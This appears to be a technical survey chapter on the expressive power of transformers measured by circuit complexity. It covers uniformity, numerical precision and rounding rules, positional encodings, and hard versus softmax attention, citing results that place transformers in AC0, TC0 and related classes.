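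Suppose each column has 10 nodes and we number the nodes column by column, starting from zero. Node 37 is node 7 of column 3. A fixed table inside the machine gives its type and its connections within the column. The only edges between columns lead into attention heads. If node 7 of each column holds the output of the first layer, node 37 is input number 3 of every attention head in the second layer. In a model that attends only to the current and earlier positions, the machine also checks that the head is in column 3 or later, so a head in column 5 receives node 37's vector and a head in column 2 does not. All this requires only division by the fixed number 10, which takes O(log n) time.

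The composition theorem turns this graph into a circuit by replacing each node with a block of gates that computes that node's component. The first gates of each block copy the last p gates of every block that feeds into it, where p is the number of bits in each value. The circuit's depth is at most the graph's depth times the depth of the deepest block, and its size is at most the number of nodes times the size of the largest block. If every component has threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, so does the whole transformer.

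For the result to be DLOGTIME-uniform, the machine must also work out which block a gate belongs to. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore require all blocks to have the same size, a power of two that a machine can compute in O(log n) time. If no component has more than n³ gates, for example, the block size can be 2 to the power 3⌈log n⌉. For n = 1,000 this is 2^30, so the last 30 binary digits of a gate's number give its place in the block, and the digits before them give the number of the node. Extra gates that copy their input fill up the smaller blocks and carry the output to the end. The L-uniform proof also pads its tables to a common size, but that size need not be a power of two, because the machine has time to multiply and divide. Ordinary long division of two numbers with O(log n) digits takes on the order of (log n)² steps, which is too many for a DLOGTIME machine.

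The logic paper's arithmetic circuits also avoid a problem with look-up tables. A DLOGTIME machine cannot fill in tables for some functions computable in logarithmic memory, because those functions take more than logarithmic time.

### Formulas with majority votes

Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved in 1990 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 contains exactly the languages that one can define in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, or FO(M). The variables of this logic stand for positions in the input string. The formula a(i) is true if position i holds the symbol a, and formulas can also compare positions and look up the binary digits of a position's number. Besides "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), the logic has a quantifier M, which means "for at least half of the positions". Merrill and Sabharwal give this example for strings of a's and b's:

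(M i. a(i)) ∧ (M j. b(j)) ∧ ¬∃k ∃ℓ (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

The formula is true when at least half of the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no position ℓ holding a b comes before a position k holding an a. Since each position holds only one symbol, the first two conditions together mean that exactly half the symbols are a's. The formula accepts aaaabbbb. It rejects aaabbbbb, which has too few a's, and baaaabbb, which has the right number of each in the wrong order.

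To turn a formula into a circuit for length n, we copy the part after each quantifier once for every position. An OR gate combines the copies for ∃, an AND gate for ∀, and the threshold gate for "at least n/2" for M. The formula above has at most two nested quantifiers, so its circuit needs on the order of n² gates. The circuit's depth is the same at every length because the formula is the same. The circuits are so uniform because one finite sentence describes the whole family.

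By the equivalence, every log-precision transformer with fixed parameters has an FO(M) sentence that gives the same answer on inputs of every length. The converse does not follow, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that transformers cannot express many FO(M) sentences. They conjecture that sentences with at most two levels of nested quantifiers are enough to simulate any transformer.

Integer division is complete for FO(M), so a single division can replace all the counting that any such transformer does on an input x. Specifically, for every x there are integers a, b and i, all definable from x in first-order logic without majority quantifiers, such that the transformer's answer is the i-th binary digit of a/b rounded down.

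### Which problems the stricter bound excludes

Allender proved that DLOGTIME-uniform threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute the permanent. The theorem depends on how quickly a machine can answer questions about a gate, and a short proof by contradiction shows where this speed matters.

Suppose such circuits could compute the permanent. Since the permanent is complete for counting problems, they could solve every problem in PP, the class of problems that ask whether at least half of all candidate solutions pass a polynomial-time check. PP contains P, and the circuits run in polynomial time, so PP would equal P. A polynomial-time algorithm could then solve any problem that consists of a fixed number of nested majority votes, each over exponentially many strings. The innermost vote is a PP problem, so we could replace it with a polynomial-time check, then do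 the same for each remaining vote, working outward.

If an algorithm can solve a problem in exponential time, we can append enough blank symbols to the input to make the running time polynomial in the new length. The padded problem is then in P, so by our assumption it has DLOGTIME-uniform threshold circuits. These circuits have constant depth, but their size is exponential in the original input length m. Time logarithmic in the padded length is polynomial in m, so a machine can answer a question about any gate in polynomial time. Each threshold gate is a vote over the gates that feed it, so evaluating the circuit takes a fixed number of nested votes. By the previous step, these votes take only polynomial time. Every exponential-time problem would then be in P, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, a classical result that machines can solve more problems when given more time.

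The last step fails for L-uniform circuits. Memory that is logarithmic in the padded length is polynomial in m, so a question about one gate may be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and the assumption does not make such problems easy. Proving that the permanent is not in L-uniform TC0 therefore still requires an assumption such as L ≠ PP.

Non-uniform circuits are even harder to rule out. The proof that VP ≠ VNP applies to non-uniform families, but only of algebraic circuits, which may be much weaker than Boolean ones. Computational Complexity illustrates this difference with two similar tests. Deciding whether some input makes a depth-two AND-OR circuit output 1 is NP-complete, whereas a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial. In November 2026, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) still treated it as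 a hypothesis that some problem in PP has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits of unrestricted depth. Allender's argument does not help here, because a non-uniform family may have no algorithm that answers questions about its gates.

### How a transformer may depend on the input length

A transformer is usually described as fully uniform, meaning that one network with fixed parameters handles every input length. In the logic paper, only the precision may grow with the input length n. An arbitrary family T₁, T₂, T₃, … is the opposite extreme, since the network for length 11 can have entirely different weights from the network for length 10.

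A family of transformers chosen arbitrarily for each input length can recognise the undecidable unary language of halting machines, as a non-uniform circuit family can. All the weights can be zero except the output bias, which is 1 at length n if the n-th machine halts and −1 if it does not.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, introduced L-uniform transformer families as a middle ground. One machine with logarithmic memory reads 1ⁿ and writes out all the weights of Tₙ. Another reads 1ⁿ and a position i in binary, and writes out the positional encoding for that position. They needed these families because at constant precision a vector of fixed length can take only a fixed number of values, too few to distinguish n positions once n is large, so the vectors must grow, and the weights with them. London and Kanade add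 that developers do something similar when they want longer contexts. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the vector length of its largest model while extending the context from 4,096 tokens to 128,000.

At log precision and fixed depth, the kind of family determines which circuits can simulate it.

| Transformer | What may change with n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully uniform, with encodings computable in O(log n) time | Precision | DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 |
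| L-uniform family | Precision, weights, vector length and encodings, if machines with logarithmic memory can produce them | L-uniform TC0 |
| Arbitrary family of polynomial size | Everything except the number of layers | Non-uniform TC0 |

Allender's theorem therefore applies only to the first row. Merrill and Sabharwal extend that row to transformers whose weights can grow in number and precision with n, as long as a machine can look up any part of the weights in O(log n) time.

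The difference between the first two rows may disappear in deeper networks. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that apply the same block of layers on the order of log n times to an input padded with polynomially many blank tokens. It proves that if precision grows with n, L-uniform families of these networks can compute exactly what fully uniform ones can. Circuits of depth O(log n) can carry out any computation that uses logarithmic memory, so they can do the work of the machine that constructs the family. Constant-depth circuits are not known to be able to do this, so the distinction matters for a single forward pass of fixed depth.

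### What a positional encoding can carry

A transformer with fixed weights can still recognise an undecidable language if its positional encoding can be any function. Let PE(i) be 1 if the i-th Turing machine halts on a blank tape, and −1 otherwise. Let the word embedding and every layer add nothing, so that the output step receives only PE(n) at the last position. This network has the same weights and encoding function at every length, and the only numbers it handles are 1 and −1. It accepts a string of n ones exactly when the n-th machine halts, so it recognises the same undecidable language as the arbitrary family above.

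Here the network reads one bit of advice, but an encoding can supply far more. With log precision and vectors of fixed length, n positions can hold on the order of n log n bits, and an encoding that depends on both i and n can supply different bits for every length. Someone could store a separate secret key for each length this way. In London and Kanade's proofs, the encodings contain a whole circuit. Each blank token stands for a gate or a wire, and its encoding specifies which other tokens the attention heads read. The circuit must be L-uniform if machines with logarithmic memory compute the encodings, but it can be arbitrary if the encodings are arbitrary.

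The theorems therefore restrict the encoding as well as the weights. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* requires a machine to compute the initial vector from the token and its position in O(log n) memory, the same limit that applies to L-uniform families. The logic paper requires O(log n) time, both for this computation and for computing the precision p from n. Svete and colleagues also restrict the temperature, a number that divides the attention scores before softmax, because it may also depend on n and could carry information.

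An encoding can satisfy the memory limit and probably still violate the time limit. Let PE(i) be 1 if the binary digits of i describe a satisfiable Boolean formula, and 0 otherwise. A formula described in O(log n) bits has at most O(log n) variables, so a machine can try every assignment in logarithmic memory. Computing the same encoding in O(log n) time would require an algorithm that solves satisfiability in time proportional to the length of the formula. The encoding would not help much with a formula that fills the whole input, because there are exponentially many formulas of length n and the encoding covers only about the n shortest formulas.

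According to Merrill and Sabharwal, standard encodings meet the time limit. This is clear for an encoding that writes the position in binary, but less clear for the sines and cosines of the original transformer, because computing them to O(log n) digits involves multiplication, and known methods of multiplying on a Turing machine take more than linear time. The upper bound still holds for them, because the circuit can compute the sine of a position itself by summing terms of a Taylor series, so the machine that describes the circuit doesn't have to.

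Simpler encodings may also make a transformer less powerful. Svete and colleagues use encodings that contain the results of division and remainder operations, which constant-precision transformers cannot compute on their own. They leave open what transformers could compute with DLOGTIME-uniform encodings, or with no encodings.

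## Numerical precision, from constant to polynomial

Theorems also cover precisions other than logarithmic, from a constant number of bits per number up to any polynomial in n. At logarithmic precision and above, the bound stays at TC0 if the machine adds exactly and rounds at the end. At constant precision, the class depends on when the machine rounds a long sum, and two reasonable rounding rules give two classes, neither of which contains the other.

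### Bits per number and bits per position

"Precision" can mean the number of bits in a whole hidden vector, as in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, or the number in each coordinate. Svete and colleagues distinguish the two. They multiply the number of coordinates (the width) by the bits per coordinate to get the volume, which is the total number of bits available at one position. The volume must be at least log n for all n positions to have distinct vectors.

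A text of a million tokens needs a volume of at least 20 bits, which can be twenty one-bit coordinates or a single 20-bit number. Either can encode any position in the text, but attention can count to a million only with the 20-bit number, because it adds vectors coordinate by coordinate and never carries a digit from one coordinate into the next. With one-bit coordinates, it would produce twenty separate sums, each cut back to one bit.

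Svete and colleagues show how much this matters for transformers padded with polynomially many blank tokens. As long as the volume is at least on the order of log n, constant precision gives AC0 and growing precision gives TC0, whatever the width. Going from logarithmic to polynomial precision adds nothing. They assume fixed-point numbers and a machine that rounds after every operation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, had argued for this rule because real hardware does not keep exact intermediate totals. Other rules change some of the bounds:

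| Bits per number | When the machine rounds a sum | Upper bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | After every addition, stopping at the largest number | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Constant | After every addition, wrapping around on overflow | ACC0 | London and Kanade |
| Constant | Once, after an exact average | FOC[+;MOD], strictly inside TC0 | *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* |
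| O(log n), fixed-point | After every addition | TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| O(log n), floating-point | Once, after an exact sum | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomial, floating-point | Once, after an exact sum | TC0 | Chiang |

### Constant precision, rounding after every addition

The bfloat16 format, common in language models, stores numbers in 16 bits with eight significant binary digits. A machine that adds ones in this format, one at a time, counts correctly up to 256. The next number in the format is 258, and 257 lies exactly halfway between them, so the tie-breaking rule rounds 256 + 1 back to 256 and the total stays there. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2, which has a context of 4,096 tokens and uses bfloat16, therefore cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the same count stops at 2^24,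 or 16,777,216.

This breaks the one-head network that accepts a string if at least half its bits are ones. On a string of 1,000 bits, the normalising sum stops growing at 256, so each position gets the weight 1/256 instead of 1/1,000. If 300 of the bits are ones, the head adds 300 copies of 1/256, but the total stops growing at 1, because 1 + 1/256 again lies halfway between two numbers in the format. The network therefore accepts the string, having computed the share of ones as 100% instead of 30%.

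Li and colleagues prove that transformers of constant depth and constant precision recognise only languages in AC0, whatever their weights and even if their width grows polynomially with n. A lookup table of constant size can carry out any operation on two constant-precision numbers, so only long sums need further argument. Adding the summands one by one requires storing only the current total, which has a constant number of possible values, so a finite automaton with those totals as its states can compute the sum.

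This automaton is weak because rounding preserves order. If we add the same number to two totals and round, the larger total cannot end up below the smaller one. Suppose a block of summands raises the total from s to t. Reading the same block again from t must leave the total at t or higher, so repeating the block never brings the total back to s. The same argument works for a block that lowers the total. Theorists call an automaton without such cycles counter-free. The automaton for parity is not counter-free, since reading a 1 takes it from "even" to "odd" and reading another 1 takes it back.

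McNaughton and Papert proved in 1971 that counter-free automata recognise exactly the languages that first-order logic can define from the symbols and the order of the positions. AC0 circuits can recognise all of these languages. London and Kanade observe that these circuits are uniform and extend the AC0 bound to L-uniform families of transformers of logarithmic width, with or without padding.

In this arithmetic, adding the same terms in a different order can give a different result. For example, a format might hold only the whole numbers from −3 to 3, with any sum that would pass a limit staying at that limit. Ten ones followed by ten minus ones then give −3 instead of the true total, 0, because the running total climbs to 3, stays there, and then falls to −3. The opposite order gives 3, and alternating the ones and minus ones gives 0.

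The upper bound also depends on how overflow is handled. If totals wrap around, as an 8-bit counter does when it passes from 255 to 0, the last binary digit of a sum of ones gives the parity of the number of ones, and no AC0 family can compute parity. London and Kanade note that with wraparound the upper bound becomes ACC0, a class inside TC0 that extends AC0 with gates that count modulo a fixed number.

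### Constant precision, rounding once

In *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, Chiang, Cholak and Pillay instead have the machine compute each average over the positions exactly and round only the result. Constant precision is then enough to compute majority. If a head averages zeros and ones and rounds down to one binary digit after the point, the result is at least 1/2 exactly when at least half of the bits are ones, at every input length. Although the stored numbers have constant precision, the sum inside the head needs about log n bits to count the ones among n bits exactly.

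The weight 1/n, which would round to zero on a long text, never has to be stored. The paper rewrites the head's output as one average divided by another:

(average of exp(sᵢⱼ) · vⱼ) / (average of exp(sᵢⱼ))

Both averages run over all positions j. Unlike the individual weights, they do not shrink as the text gets longer.

The upper bound for these transformers is a logic called FOC[+;MOD]. Its formulas can test which symbol a position holds and what remainder the position leaves when divided by a fixed number. They can count the positions that pass such a test, and compare counts using addition and multiplication by constants. They cannot express that one position comes before another. The strings with equally many zeros and ones, for example, satisfy

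∃x (∃⁼ˣp. Q₀(p) ∧ ∃⁼ˣp. Q₁(p))

which means that for some number x, exactly x positions hold a 0 and exactly x positions hold a 1.

The proof translates a transformer into this logic by writing one formula for each bit of each number in the network. Each number has only a constant number of possible values, so operations at a single position become finite case distinctions. The positional encodings are sines and cosines with rational frequencies, so they repeat after a fixed period, and a position's remainder modulo that period determines its encoding. The logic computes averages one binary digit at a time. Suppose three positions hold 1.25, 1.5 and 1.5, which are 1.01, 1.10 and 1.10 in binary. The units digit is 1 at three positions, the halves digit at two and the quarters digit at one, so the sum is 3 + 2/2 + 1/4 = 4.25. The average is 17/12, which equals 1 + 1/4 + 2/12. The proof keeps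 the 2/12 in an extra digit, whose place value shrinks as n grows, and drops that digit at the end to leave 1.25.

FOC[+;MOD] is strictly smaller than uniform TC0, because uniform threshold circuits can recognize the language of n zeros followed by n ones and no formula in the logic can define it. Any one formula uses only finitely many divisors. Let M be their product, and take the string of M zeros followed by M ones. Positions 1 and M + 1 leave the same remainder for every divisor in the formula, so swapping their symbols changes none of the counts. The formula therefore gives the same result on the original string and the swapped one, which starts with a 1 and so is not in the language.

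A similar argument shows that the counting logic cannot define the language of any number of zeros followed by any number of ones, which is in AC0. The logic can define majority, which is not in AC0, so neither class contains the other. Short summaries of the field often omit the rounding rule and can then seem to contradict each other about constant precision, but the AC0 bound and the counting logic bound are each correct for the arithmetic used in its proof.

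The logic result is also narrower than the AC0 bound, because it covers only transformers in which every position attends to all the others. When positions can read only earlier ones, as in models that generate text, the translation would apparently need to express "p comes before q". The paper leaves that case to future work.

### Why logarithmic precision is a natural threshold

Counting to n takes about log n bits, and distinguishing neighbouring shares, k/n and (k + 1)/n, takes about log n binary digits after the point. Li and colleagues trace the popularity of log precision to Merrill and Sabharwal's argument that a head needs this many bits to average over the whole input. Log precision also avoids the problem with bfloat16, because a format with at least log n significant bits can add n ones without rounding.

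The order of rounding still matters for most sums, because their terms are not all ones. Li and colleagues prove that the TC0 bound still holds with rounding after every addition if the numbers are fixed-point. Adding two fixed-point numbers creates no new digits after the point, so rounding changes the total only when it would pass the largest or smallest number in the format, and then it sets the total to that limit. If this happens, the final total equals the last limit it reached plus all later terms. Threshold circuits can compute all the exact partial sums in parallel and determine the result from maxima and minima of these sums. The automaton argument would not work here, because the depth of its circuits grows with the number of states, which is now polynomial in n.

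Li and colleagues leave the question open for floating-point numbers, even with a constant number of exponent bits. After each addition the machine drops some digits, and how many it drops depends on the size of the current total, so the exact partial sums no longer determine the answer.

A weaker bound still holds for log-precision transformers that add floating-point numbers from left to right. A machine simulating the transformer has to store only the current total and a few counters, which fit in logarithmic memory, and it can recompute the results of earlier layers as needed. If the weights and encodings can also be computed in logarithmic memory, the transformer lies in L. It therefore cannot solve P-complete problems unless L = P, and it cannot solve the planning problem whether or not L = P. The bound does not rule out evaluating Boolean formulas, since that problem lies in L.

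### Polynomial precision

Chiang shows that a softmax transformer stays in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 even if its floating-point numbers have polynomially many bits. The proof again assumes that the machine adds exactly and then rounds. It needs a new circuit for addition, because the integers in Merrill and Sabharwal's method would be exponentially long.

Let p be the number of significant binary digits. Chiang groups the summands into blocks by their exponents. Two numbers share a block if their exponents differ by less than 2p + ⌈log n⌉, or if a chain of such steps connects them. A block has at most n members, so its exponents span at most n(2p + ⌈log n⌉). That span is polynomial, so the circuit can add the block's members exactly, as integers.

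The circuit compares all pairs of exponents in parallel, because following the chains link by link would take too much depth. It marks each exponent that has no smaller exponent within the permitted distance. These marked exponents are the bottoms of the blocks. Two numbers with different exponents are in different blocks exactly when some marked exponent is greater than the smaller of their exponents and at most the larger.

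The gaps between blocks are so wide that the block with the largest sum almost always determines the rounded total by itself. If that sum lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, the circuit uses the sign of the next-largest block sum to decide which way to round.

For example, take p = 3 and the four numbers 4 · 2⁷, 5 · 2⁶, 5 · 2⁻⁴ and −4 · 2⁻⁵. The permitted distance is 2 · 3 + 2 = 8, so the first two numbers form one block and the last two another. The first block adds up to 512 + 320 = 832, which is exactly halfway between 768 and 896, the nearest numbers with three significant bits. The second block adds up to 0.1875, which is positive, so the circuit rounds up to 896. If the second block's sum were even slightly negative, the circuit would round down to 768.

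The exponential uses the same Taylor series as before, with roughly two terms per bit of precision. These terms contain high powers of long numbers, so the proof relies on a theorem by Hesse, Allender and Barrington that uniform TC0 circuits can multiply n numbers together. Layer normalisation also needs square roots. To find √x, the circuit writes x as r · 2^k, where k is even and r lies between 1/4 and 1, and expands √r as a Taylor series around 1. Each further term reduces the error bound by a quarter. For x = 20, r = 0.3125 and k = 6, so √x = √0.3125 · 2³ ≈ 0.559 · 8 ≈ 4.47. To round √r correctly, the circuit squares the midpoint between representable values nearest to its approximation and compares the result with r.

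At 1,000 tokens, n² bits means a million bits for every number, and Chiang grants that these levels of precision are far beyond practical use. The theorem is still informative because it shows that the limits on log-precision transformers don't come from coarse arithmetic.

### From precision to a decision margin

A theorem about p-bit transformers always depends on some rounding rule. Chiang removes this dependence by limiting the error of the final output instead. Let T(w) be the output of a softmax transformer on the string w, computed with exact real numbers. For every error bound ε(n) of the form 2^(−poly(n)), there is a function T̂ in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 such that

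|T̂(w) − T(w)| ≤ ε(n)

for every string w of length n.

The proof tracks how an error grows through the network. Most operations multiply it by at most a constant, but adding n numbers can multiply it by n. Since the depth is constant, the total growth is polynomial in n, and relatively few extra bits at the start compensate for it. For example, ten successive sums over 1,000 positions could magnify an error by 1,000 to the tenth power, which requires about 100 extra bits.

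The constants are bounded for two reasons. First, Hahn showed in 2020 that the numbers inside such a network stay below a limit that does not depend on n. Second, Chiang requires the network to add a positive constant to the variance before layer normalisation divides by its square root, as standard implementations do. Without that constant, a tiny error in a variance close to zero could change the quotient enormously.

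The theorem implies that any language an exact softmax transformer recognises with margin 2^(−poly(n)) is in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. A transformer T recognises a language with margin ε(n) if T(w) > ε(n) for every string w of length n in the language and T(w) < −ε(n) for every other string of that length. An approximation of T(w) with error at most ε(n) then has the same sign as T(w), so it correctly decides whether w is in the language.

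This margin is extremely small. The majority network outputs the share of ones minus 1/2, which is always at least 1/(2n) away from zero on strings of odd length n. At n = 1,001 this minimum is about 0.0005, while 2^(−n) has 301 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. Chiang suggests studying margins of the form 1/poly(n) as more realistic, since O(log n) bits are enough to achieve an error of that size.

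The theorem does not cover an exact transformer whose outputs approach zero faster than 2^(−poly(n)) on some sequence of inputs. In a deep network the outputs are exponentials of quotients of other exponentials, and the proof gives no lower bound on the nonzero absolute values of such an expression. The theorem also does not cover networks that normalise without the added constant.

The theorem is stated for any softmax transformer, but it needs a restriction on the weights too. A one-head network that accepts when the share of ones in its input exceeds an uncomputable number β recognises an undecidable language, because a procedure for deciding that language could be used to compute β digit by digit. This happens even when the margin is no smaller than a fixed power of 1/n, as is the case for almost every β. The uniform bound can therefore hold only if a uniform circuit can produce the digits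 of the weights, as it can for rational weights.

### Which setting describes a deployed model

In a deployed model, the bits per number can be a constraint, but the volume never is, since a hidden vector has thousands of coordinates. Models commonly store numbers in 16 or 8 bits, but graphics processors usually add the products in 32-bit registers and round to the shorter format afterwards. A 32-bit register can count to 2^24, more than the length of almost any text a model reads. London and Kanade likewise say that full 32-bit precision will almost always exceed log n for realistic inputs.

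Among the constant-precision models, the one that computes exact averages and rounds once is therefore a closer match than the one that rounds to 16 bits after every addition. Suppose a head averages 10,001 bits, of which 5,000 are ones, and the machine rounds only the result to bfloat16. The true share is about 0.49995, which is stored as 0.5. The majority network wrongly accepts this input, but it can still count well enough to test whether the share of ones is above roughly 49.9%, and that test is also outside AC0.

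Experiments also fit this reading. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that learned majority and continued to solve it on longer inputs, although a theory based on AC0 predicts that majority should be hard for them. Li and colleagues trained transformers in a 16-bit format to add numbers modulo 2 and modulo 7 without intermediate steps. They see no conflict with their AC0 theorem, because their sequences were short enough for 16 bits to behave like logarithmic precision.

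Quantisation, which compresses a trained model by storing its numbers in fewer bits, makes constant precision a more realistic assumption. London and Kanade mention models with 8, 4 and 1.58 bits per weight. They find that the precision of the weights matters less than that of the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If both have constant precision, their AC0 bound applies. If only the weights do, a padded transformer can still simulate threshold circuits, provided its feedforward layers can compare a number exactly with a threshold.

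Parallel hardware rarely adds from left to right, and Li and colleagues leave other orders to future work. A common alternative is to add neighbours in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on. This often improves accuracy in practice. For example, if a machine adds 1,024 ones this way in bfloat16, every intermediate total is a power of two, so the answer is exact.

In theory, however, this order makes constant-precision sums harder to compute. For example, suppose a format contains only −1, 0 and 1, and any sum outside that range is replaced by the nearest limit. If 0 means true and −1 means false, the sum of two truth values is their AND. Adding 1 changes the code to 1 for true and 0 for false, and the sum of two values is then their OR. Adding −1 restores the first code. So the eight numbers x, y, 1, 1, z, w, 1, 1, added as a tournament, give 1 if (x AND y) OR (z AND w) is true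 and 0 otherwise.

Longer lists can evaluate any Boolean formula in the same way. Polynomial length is enough, because every formula has an equivalent one of logarithmic depth and polynomial size. Parity has such formulas, so no AC0 family can compute these sums. Evaluating formulas is complete for NC1, so TC0 circuits can compute these sums only if TC0 = NC1. The construction depends on totals that constantly reach the limits of a tiny format, and 32-bit registers are wide enough to avoid this in ordinary use. But a proof for left-to-right or exact sums does not automatically extend to the order in which the hardware adds.

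## Hard, averaging and softmax attention

At constant precision, the rounding problems all come from summing over positions inside an attention head. A head that copies the vector of a single position avoids them because it has no sum to round. The class of circuits that can simulate a transformer therefore depends on how its heads turn scores into weights.

### Three rules for turning scores into weights

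Suppose a head has computed the scores s₁, …, sₙ for one position, and let M be the set of positions with the highest score. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on a single member of M, usually the leftmost:

αⱼ = 1 if j is the smallest number in M, and 0 otherwise

Averaging hard attention splits the weight evenly among the |M| members of M:

αⱼ = 1/|M| if j is in M, and 0 otherwise

Softmax attention gives every position some weight. The version below includes a temperature τ, a positive number that divides the scores and equals 1 in the standard formula:

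αⱼ = exp(sⱼ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))

For three positions with the scores (2, 2, 1), the rules give these weights:

| Attention | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard (leftmost) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging hard | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 0.49999 | 0.49999 | 0.00002 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, softmax weights approach those of averaging hard attention. Multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so a network whose parameters grow during training moves towards averaging hard attention. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) calls this saturated attention and cites evidence that pretrained models such as RoBERTa and T5 come close to it.

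Papers use "hard attention" for both of the first two rules, even though the two differ in computational power. Transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0, whereas one averaging head can compute majority, which is outside AC0.

### Unique hard attention stays in AC0 at any precision

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, prove the AC0 bound without limiting precision. The vectors may contain arbitrary real numbers, and the functions that compute scores and new vectors may also be arbitrary. In the proof, they count how many different vectors can occur at one position.

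Before the first layer, a vector depends only on the token, its position and the length n. With an alphabet of a symbols, at most a · n different vectors can occur on inputs of length n. In each layer, the new vector at a position depends on the old one and on the H vectors that the H heads copied. If N vectors were possible before the layer, at most N^(H+1) are possible after it. After k layers the number is therefore at most

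(a · n)^((H+1)^k)

which is polynomial in n because H and k are fixed. For binary strings of length 100 and one head per layer, there are at most 200 possible vectors at the start, 40,000 after one layer and 1.6 billion after two. There are about 10^30 such strings, so a single position can retain very little about the whole input.

A circuit can therefore represent each vector by a label of O(log n) bits, even if the vector's coordinates have infinitely many digits. It doesn't need the exact scores either, since unique hard attention depends only on their order. Hao and colleagues list all the scores that can occur, sort them and replace each one by its rank.

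In the circuit for one head, look-up tables compute the rank for every pair of positions, and further tables compare every two ranks. For each position j, one AND gate checks that j wins or ties all its comparisons, and another checks that no earlier position does. Exactly one position passes both tests. AND gates then let through that position's label and block the others, and OR gates collect the result. This takes eleven levels of gates per layer and no threshold gates.

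A network of this kind can still solve some problems that no finite automaton can. Hao and colleagues construct one with two layers that recognises palindromes. Suppose the input is abcca followed by an end marker, so that n = 6. In the first layer, each position i attends to position 6 − i and compares the two letters. This layer flags positions 2 and 4 as mismatches, and it always flags the end marker. In the second layer, every position attends to the leftmost flag. The end marker therefore attends to position 2, and the network rejects. On abcba, only the end marker is flagged, so it attends to itself and the network accepts.

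The proof allows arbitrary functions and positional encodings, so it gives only non-uniform circuits. Altabaa and colleagues note that uniform AC0 bounds are possible for some encodings. The proof's bound is also not tight. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof by Barceló and colleagues that no transformer with unique hard attention can recognize certain AC0 languages.

### An exact result for masked networks

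The upper and lower bounds coincide for one kind of unique hard attention. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies networks without positional encodings, where all information about order comes from masks that restrict what each position can attend to. For example, a strict future mask lets a position attend only to earlier positions, not to itself.

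A language is star-free if one can build it from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using only union, concatenation and complement. The repetitions of ab (ab, abab, ababab and so on) form a star-free language, because they are the strings that don't start with b, don't end with a and contain neither aa nor bb. The even-length strings of a's don't form a star-free language, although a two-state finite automaton recognises them. The star-free languages are exactly those that counter-free automata recognise, and exactly those that first-order logic with order defines.

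The counting argument is stronger without positional encodings, because the initial vector then depends only on the token. The number of possible vectors at each layer no longer grows with n, so a constant number of bits is enough to label them. Each bit is a true-or-false statement about a position, and Yang and colleagues translate these statements into linear temporal logic, whose main operator is "since". The formula "φ since ψ" holds at a position if ψ held at some earlier position and φ has held at every position in between.

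In the other direction, a single head can evaluate "φ since ψ" by attending to the most recent earlier position where ψ is true or φ is false, and checking whether ψ is true there. For example, "b since #" is true at the final # of a string if there is an earlier # and every symbol between the last two # signs is b. At the end of a#bb#, the head attends to the first #, so the formula is true, while at the end of #ba#, it attends to the a, so the formula is false. Kamp proved in 1968 that linear temporal logic defines exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with order, which completes the equivalence.

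Small changes to the network change the class:

- If the mask also lets a position attend to itself, as in standard transformers, the network recognises only those star-free languages in which repeating a symbol never matters. It can no longer recognise the repetitions of ab, since it cannot distinguish ab from aab.
- With sines and cosines of rational frequency as encodings, the network recognises exactly the regular languages in AC0. These include the strings of a's with even length, but not parity.
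- Extra layers always help if the network uses only future masks and breaks ties to the right. For every k, some language needs k + 1 layers. One example is the set of strings over a, b and c that contain k + 1 consecutive a's once all the c's are deleted.

### Averaging hard attention can count

The one-head majority network with zero queries and keys also works with averaging hard attention, because its scores are all equal and every position ties for the highest. Merrill and colleagues use a network of this kind to show that transformers with averaging hard attention can compute functions outside AC0. They also trained one-layer softmax transformers on majority, using strings with an average length of 50, and tested them on strings with average lengths up to 250. The networks learned the task, and those without positional encodings generalised best to longer strings.

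Averaging hard attention can also imitate unique hard attention in a network with the usual components, namely rational numbers, products of queries and keys, and ReLU networks. It breaks ties by subtracting a small multiple of the position from each score. For example, subtracting j/100 from the score at position j turns the scores (2, 2, 1) into (1.99, 1.98, 0.97), so the leftmost tied position has the only maximum. For each n, Hao and colleagues choose a multiple small enough that it never reverses the order of two unequal scores. Since majority is not in AC0, averaging hard attention is strictly more powerful than unique hard attention.

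The counting argument fails for averages, because a head can average over any subset of the positions and there are 2^n subsets. Merrill and colleagues show how much information one average can hold. If position i holds a 1, they encode it as 1 divided by the i-th prime number, and otherwise as 0. For the string 1011, the values add up to

1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 59/70

The denominator 70 factors as 2 · 5 · 7, so positions 1, 3 and 4 hold ones. Each encoded value takes only O(log n) bits, but the sum encodes the whole string. If the only restriction on the function applied after attention is that its output is not much longer than its input, that function can be chosen to recognize any language, including undecidable ones. Proving an upper bound for averaging hard attention therefore requires restricting either the numbers or the functions.

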